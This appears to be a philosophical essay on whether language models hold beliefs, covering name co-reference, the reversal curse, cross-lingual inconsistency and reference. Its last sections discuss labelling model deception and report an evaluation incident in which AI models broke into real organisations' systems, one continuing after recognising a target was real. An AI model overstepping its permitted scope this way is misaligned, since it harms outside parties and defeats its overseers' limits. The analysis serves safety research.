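The Jack Back case resembles the Clark Kent case but differs in an important way. Lois has a settled opinion about Clark Kent and would defend it, whereas nothing suggests that Pythia had a settled opinion about Jack Back. "Actor" is a likely answer when the question is what somebody with a Wikipedia page does for a living, and a person who had never heard the name might have guessed the same.

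What a model learns about a person under one name also seems to help it answer questions that use another. For models whose training data is public, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name occurred in that data. Accuracy on questions using a person's official name depended on how often the person was mentioned under any name. After they controlled for this, the frequency of the official name itself had almost no effect. These results count against the idea that a model keeps a separate set of facts for each name.

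Developers can also try to give a model a new belief, for example by training it on invented documents that treat a falsehood as fact. According to Smith and colleagues, work by Slocum and others shows that this sometimes succeeds, but is more likely to fail when the falsehood is implausible. Asking about the same person under another name would be a useful further check. We might train a model to say that David Guetta is a dentist. If it still says that Jack Back, Guetta's other name, is a DJ, although it treated the two names as interchangeable before the training, we have probably changed its response to a name without changing what it believes about the man.

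### The same fact the other way round

A model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists it as typical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained only on facts stated in one direction almost never got the reverse right. Its success rate rose to 50% when they changed the training data, so the way such models work does not make the failure inevitable.

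The usual shorthand, that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A", can mislead. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Alice may be a doctor without being the doctor you are asking about. A fair test uses the inverse relation, such as *wife of* for *husband of*.

A model that fails a fair test may not believe that Bob's wife is Alice. On Stalnaker's account, believing this is the same as believing that Alice's husband is Bob, because the two claims are true in the same situations. But a believer should be disposed to act on the belief whether asked about Alice or about Bob. *DiffER* (2026) describes one explanation of the failure, which is that these networks store facts like a one-way index, where "Alice" leads to "Bob" but not the reverse. Such a state seems closer to the ant's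 response to oleic acid than to a belief with many uses.

People have one-way recall too. A student may know that *loutre* means "otter" but fail to produce *loutre* when asked for the French. We don't conclude that she lacks the belief, because she will recognise the word if we suggest it. We can give the model the same help by asking whether Bob's wife is Alice, Carol or Diane. If it reliably chooses Alice, the problem is retrieval. If it chooses at random, we should report only that it can complete one sentence.

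One-way storage could also allow substitution in only one direction, a pattern that Lois never shows. A model that has learned "Jack Back is David Guetta" only in that order might use what it knows about Guetta to answer questions about Jack Back, but not use what it learns about Jack Back to answer questions about Guetta. In reports of its beliefs, we could then replace "David Guetta" with "Jack Back", but not the reverse.

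### The same fact in another language

Kripke's Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie" and rejects "London is pretty". Many language models also give conflicting answers in different languages. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight open models 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked whether each was true. On average, of the claims a model judged correctly in English, it misjudged 15.7% in another language.

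The smallest model, Llama-3B, did worst. Each model's score is how often it rated a true claim above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic. Yet a probe of its internal activity while it read the Arabic claims scored 0.871, so that activity contained information about which claims were true that the model's answers didn't reflect.

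A probe might compute the answers itself rather than detect them in the model, so Ahmad and colleagues also changed the model's activity. They shifted and rotated the Arabic states at up to three layers to line up with the English ones, and changed nothing else. The Arabic score rose to 0.841. They had fitted the rotation to other claims, and a rotation preserves the distances between states, so it couldn't have supplied the missing answers. Across all the models, the adjustment closed about three quarters of the gap between English and the other languages. They estimate that a little under half of the original gap came from information the models had but failed to express, and the rest from information that was weaker outside English.

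Defending models against their failures requires this kind of evidence. But Llama-3B's Arabic state does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion and badly on their use criterion, at least before the adjustment. Kripke's stronger principle implies that the model doesn't believe the claims it fails to accept in Arabic. I would rather say that it has information about those claims that it can't use in Arabic.

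Newer and larger models still answer inconsistently across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports unstable answers in four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) finds that larger models are more accurate, but that several with over 20 billion parameters still vary noticeably between languages. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), the inconsistency has shifted to harder tasks and rarer facts as models have improved, but it remains.

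Training a model to be consistent isn't a simple solution either. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that made answers most consistent did not carry over to open-ended questions. So a model can learn to give matching answers in one format without forming a single belief behind them.

### Two ways of thinking, or no belief?

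A model that answers "true" in English and "false" in Turkish may be less consistent than Pierre, who would give the same answer in French tomorrow and the same contrary answer in English. The model might have answered "true" in Turkish on the next attempt. *Knowledge Localization* finds that answers vary more from one attempt to the next in languages with less training data, so some of the disagreement between languages is variation within one of them.

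Researchers can separate the two by asking each question many times in varied wording, as *Inference-Time Steering* did with ten attempts at each of two settings for randomness. They can also tell the model that the two names belong to one thing. Lois would change her mind about a great deal if we told her that Clark Kent is Superman, but a model that had been guessing would have nothing to revise.

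| How the model answers | A similar person | What we can report |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily under both names, but differently, until it learns that the names co-refer | Lois or Pierre | It thinks of one thing in two ways |
| Steadily under one name and erratically under the other | Someone who doesn't know the second name | It has a belief that we can report with the first name only |
| Erratically under both | Someone who is guessing | It has no stable belief on the matter |
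| Badly in one language, although an adjustment inside the model brings out the right answers | Someone who can't find the words | It has the information but can't express it in that language |

The published averages don't show how many failures belong in each row. A model that scores no better than chance in Arabic could be guessing, or it could be consistently right about half the claims and consistently wrong about the rest. Only the consistent errors would make it at all like Pierre. Even then, we would need to check that the wrong answers also guide its other behavior in Arabic, such as the advice it gives.

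### Can a model have beliefs about Paris?

When a model says different things about Guetta and Jack Back, who are the same man, we would like to report that it believes both things of him. Kaplan allows this report only if the man played the right part in how the model came to have a name for him. Burge requires the model to have a relation to the man that isn't purely conceptual. A system that has only processed text may have no such connection to anything except text.

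In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) states the doubt in Russell's terms. We know some things by acquaintance, as when we see a chair and think "this chair", but a model trained only on text perceives nothing. We know other things by description, but that requires comparing the description with the facts, which the model doesn't do. On this view, neither the words it handles nor its internal states refer to anything outside it. Davidson's complaint about the computer that had never had contact with dogs supports the same conclusion.

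Kaplan's example of a police artist suggests how a language model's states could be about Paris. The artist knows the criminal only from witnesses, but the sketch is still of the criminal. Similarly, people wrote about Paris because of what they saw there, and the model's states came about through what they wrote. Most of us are connected to Cicero only through what others have said about him. If hearing about something from others is enough for the artist, it is hard to see why it can't be enough for the model.

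A sceptic can reply that the artist has seen plenty of faces and understands what the witnesses are doing. We also intend to use Cicero's name for the man other people were talking about, and perhaps a model has no such intention. This worry is reasonable, but it casts doubt on whether the model has any beliefs at all, not only on whether it has beliefs about particular things. Anyone who thinks the model passes the tests for belief has already set this worry aside.

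I think Kaplan's causal condition is plausibly met for things that people have often written about from experience. But a model can also describe things for which it is not met. If a model invents a book and attributes it to a real author, there is no book for its beliefs to be about. And if it works out that one spy must be shorter than all the others, it is no better placed than Ralph to have a belief about that particular spy.

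Burge's condition is harder to meet by hearsay, because it requires something like the thought "that one". But besides processing text from the past, many models can now send a request to a particular computer and act on what comes back. On Burge's approach, we can have beliefs about a stranger on the telephone because she is the one speaking to us, and a model that exchanges messages with a computer seems to be in much the same position.

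### Lies and other contradictions

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To decide whether a model is being deceptive, rather than mistaken or playing a part, we have to know what it believes. Researchers building a lie detector for models need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that we don't yet have enough.

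A common way to produce such examples is to record a model's answer in one setting and check whether the model contradicts it in another. Smith and colleagues object that the second setting may have changed the model's belief, as the prompt about Qwen seems to have done. Lois's case suggests another objection. If she tells a colleague that Clark Kent can't fly, she is wrong but not lying, even though she believes that Superman, the same man, can fly. Likewise, a model that calls a claim true in English and false in Arabic, or says one thing about Guetta and another about Jack Back, may be saying what it believes each time.

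We therefore can't show that a model is lying by comparing its statement with a transparent report of its beliefs. We need an opaque report, because we have to know that the model rejects the statement under the way of thinking it uses when making it. The report needn't be perfectly precise. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no definite answer to whether he believes that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or on some flat surface, but this doesn't matter if he is lying about whether he has the card with him.

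### Real systems in a misconfigured test

Sometimes the detail does matter. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, 2026, describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. The models' task was to find hidden information on a practice network. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them with access.

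Here are two reports of what a model believed:

- Of a real company's system, the model believed that it was part of the test.
- The model believed that a real company's system was part of the test.

In the transparent report, "a real company's system" is our description, and the model may have taken the system for a simulated one. If we read the second report as opaque, it implies that the model thought of the system as a real company's and still counted it as part of the test. The models' connection to the object isn't much of a problem here, because they were exchanging data with the systems.

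Going by Anthropic's account, only the transparent report fits most of what happened in two of the three incidents. One model, Mythos 5, wrote early on that its plan would be wrong if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and never reconsidered. When other organisations' systems reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. An internal research model also treated the systems it reached as simulated. Later in the run, it worked out that its target was real, and it stopped.

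The opaque report fits the remaining incident better. In four runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic doesn't give the model's reasoning in the other two when it describes the incident, but it later says that models that recognised a real system and continued did so because they assumed this was part of the challenge. If so, the opaque report is true of all four runs from the moment the model recognised that the system was real.

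The words inside the that-clause also matter. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both believed of a real system that it was "part of the test". For Mythos 5 this meant that the system was simulated, but for Opus 4.7 it came to mean that a real system was a permitted target. Mythos 5 was therefore wrong about where it was. Opus 4.7's mistake, about what it was allowed to do to other people's property, is more worrying because telling it the truth about its surroundings would not have been enough to stop it. Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

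All this relies on the reasoning that the models wrote down. Smith and colleagues consider written reasoning a sound basis for labelling deception in current models, but warn that it doesn't always match what produces a model's behaviour. The research model's actions matched its written reasoning, since it stopped when it concluded that the target was real. We have no such check on Mythos 5, which may have settled on the belief that allowed it to finish the task. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Researchers could make one in a properly sealed simulation by giving a model steadily better evidence that its target is real and outside the exercise. If the model stops once the evidence is good, that supports the false-belief explanation. If it finds a new reason to continue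 each time, we should look for the explanation in its goals.
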